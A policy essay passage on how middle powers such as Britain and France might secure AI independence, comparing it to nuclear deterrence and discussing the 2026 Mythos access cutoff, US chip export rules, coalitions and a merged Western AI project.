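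The source of a cyberattack can be hard to identify. If Britain damaged a Chinese data centre, Beijing might blame the United States and retaliate against American projects or forces. This would be a version of Kahn's catalytic war, and it gives Washington the same reason to fear entrapment as the prospect of an independent French nuclear strike did. More saboteurs would therefore probably reduce stability unless states became much better at telling a dangerous project from an ordinary one. Britain and France could contribute more by helping to find out what a rival was building than by adding threats to attack it.

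### When a patron cuts off access

The shutdown of June 2026 left foreign users without Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for less than three weeks. On 27 June, Reuters' *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) reported that Washington was letting Anthropic supply some "trusted" American firms. The Commerce Department then lifted the restrictions, and customers began to regain access on 1 July, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*.

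For allied governments the episode was still a clear example of abandonment. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) points out that Anthropic had extended access to Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries less than two weeks before the order. The US government did not give Anthropic specific details of its security concern. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way round the safeguards on Fable, which had nothing to do with whether Britain or Japan was a reliable ally. An ally can therefore lose access because of a dispute in which it has no part.

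A model that an American company runs for foreign customers resembles the American bombs stored in Germany, which only Washington can release. Britain has more control over Trident because the missiles are already on British submarines. The closest AI equivalent is a model whose weights a government has downloaded and can run on its own computers.

Owning the computers does not remove the dependence either. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on remote access to advanced AI chips. Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips had been able to rent computing power from data centres in other countries. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule aims to stop companies from avoiding existing restrictions in this way.

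*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a rule that took effect on 19 November. Anyone who exports or resells advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", about what 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. Linked data centres count together. The rule applies worldwide and also covers later changes in how a data centre uses its chips. Centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.

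The rule is aimed at China but also affects countries that are not American adversaries. Washington considers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand likely routes for diversion, so they now need licences for advanced chips, with an exception for some American-owned companies. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI technology*, adds that overseas data centres serving companies in countries such as China and Russia will have to identify their end users.

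A government that builds its AI on American chips therefore accepts American conditions on who may use them. The rule gives the United States no way to turn off chips it has already exported, so an ally could keep using them after a quarrel, much as Britain could with Trident. Under a strict reading of "without another state's permission", a British programme that needed American chips for every new model would hardly count as a decision centre.

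Hedging nevertheless carries over better than deterrence. An ally with a reasonably good model of its own can keep its hospitals, tax offices and cyber defences running while Washington reconsiders, and this benefit doesn't depend on what Moscow or Beijing believes. Several independent providers are also harder to disable than one, whether by an attack, a technical fault or a government order. But a national model offers only limited protection from what other countries do with theirs, and it would not stop a reckless foreign developer from causing a disaster that crossed borders.

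### Coalitions and a single Western project

Few countries could afford such a programme alone. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) starts from the premise that no middle power, meaning an influential country well behind the United States and China, can match either of them on its own. It argues that middle powers can keep some real choice over their technology by working together. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) calls for Britain to help organise that cooperation. In *Middle Powers in the New Technology Order*, Tapscott (2026) proposes giving AI a central place in a charter between Canada and the European Union, modelled on the Atlantic Charter that Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in 1941.

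There is also a safety argument for coalitions. The Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for research proposals worth about $10 million, argues that AI is more likely to be safe if a wider range of democracies shapes it. This is compatible with the race model, even though that model seems to imply the opposite, because most of the roles the foundation has in mind do not require another frontier AI model. Middle powers could supply parts for chips, test other countries' systems and act as neutral inspectors for an agreement between the great powers. Inspectors would not add a competitor to the race, and they might make a joint slowdown easier to accept.

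Winter-Levy and colleagues recommend that middle powers look for parts of the AI supply chain that the leading countries cannot easily do without. They think such leverage would be useful in almost every future they considered, and most useful when AI threatened middle powers most. It is the nearest thing middle powers have to a deterrent threat in AI. If Washington cut off a middle power's access to a model, that country could hold back equipment or materials that American companies need. The threat would be aimed at a patron that might abandon an ally, whereas British and French nuclear weapons are aimed at an aggressor. It would also be easier to believe than a threat of nuclear retaliation, because a government can hold back a few shipments at a time without risking national destruction. However, the government would lose money and goodwill by carrying out the threat, and a coalition's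 members may disagree about when to accept those losses.

Caffarra (2026), in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, attacks a related plan in which Europe would contribute its industrial data and expertise and rely on American companies for the frontier models. Caffarra argues that closer integration with those companies would make Europe more captive to them. The objection is fair, because dependence is mutual only if both sides would suffer from a break. A European carmaker that had rebuilt its factories around one American model might suffer far more than the company that supplied it. De Gaulle made much the same complaint about the Nassau terms.

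The opposite course would be to merge the Western programmes into a single project. Armstrong and colleagues thought encouraging teams to merge was usually the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams. In their model, with an enmity of 0.5 and teams that know only their own capability, going from three teams to two lowers the chance of disaster from 63 to 56 per cent when skill matters little, but raises it from 1.6 to 3 per cent when skill matters a lot. The model leaves out the main attraction of a merger, which is that a combined project might have a bigger lead and could therefore be more careful.

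A merger that gathered most of the world's best researchers and chips into a single Western project might look to rivals very much like the bid for dominance that MAIM is meant to punish, so China would have more reason to sabotage it or speed up its own work. *Against racing to AGI* argues for deterrence and specific forms of cooperation rather than trying to win the race. A merger would also make safety depend more on one set of tests. If three separate programmes each check a dangerous method and any one can warn the others, they have three chances to notice the fault.

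The value of a merger to Britain or France would depend on its terms. If Washington kept the final say over who could use the model, the allies would have paid for a project that could still shut them out. If every partner had a veto, the project would be slower but less likely to release a model that only one government thought safe. This choice resembles the one between coordinated planning and shared control of nuclear weapons. However, requiring consent for a nuclear launch weakens the threat on which deterrence depends, while requiring consent to release a dangerous model has no comparable drawback.

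### Keeping up with the frontier

Britain could keep Polaris in service for 28 years because its missiles only had to get through Soviet defences, which improved slowly. An AI programme that had to match the best systems would face a standard that rose every few months. McNamara's charge of obsolescence therefore probably applies more strongly to AI than it did to missiles. This is an inference from the pace of progress, and no middle power has yet spent a decade trying to stay at the frontier.

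The consequences depend on two quantities that Winter-Levy and colleagues use to describe possible futures: how fast the best systems improve, and the "frontier premium", their term for the gap between the best systems and open-source or other cheap alternatives. If a European programme always trails the leaders by a year and progress becomes three times as fast, that year will leave it as far behind as three years would have before.

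An old model can still work well for translating documents or checking tax returns, but it may not be good enough for cyber defence, because an attacker with a newer model can find flaws that the defender's model misses. A government that wants AI mainly as insurance could therefore use an older system for most of its work and focus its spending on the few tasks where it has to keep up.

When the frontier premium is small, a government can download a cheap model nearly as good as the best and has little need to build its own. When it is large, a national programme is much more valuable but also much harder to sustain. Winter-Levy and colleagues describe an extreme case, "Chokepoint World", in which progress is fast, computing power brings large gains, and one company or a small group has systems that others cannot copy. The United States would then have the incentive and the ability to restrict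 access, as it did in June 2026. Allies would most want an independent programme in this situation, but they would also be least able to build one.

More than 60 countries have published a national AI strategy, but only a handful have backed theirs with dedicated public investment in computing power, according to the World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026). The report advises governments to manage the risks of dependence instead of trying to build every part of the system themselves. Britain made a similar choice when it bought Polaris and then Trident from the United States. It could accept that dependence because a missile lasts for decades. But a state that wanted to stay near the frontier of AI would have to keep buying new chips, and each purchase would give the United States another chance to change the terms.
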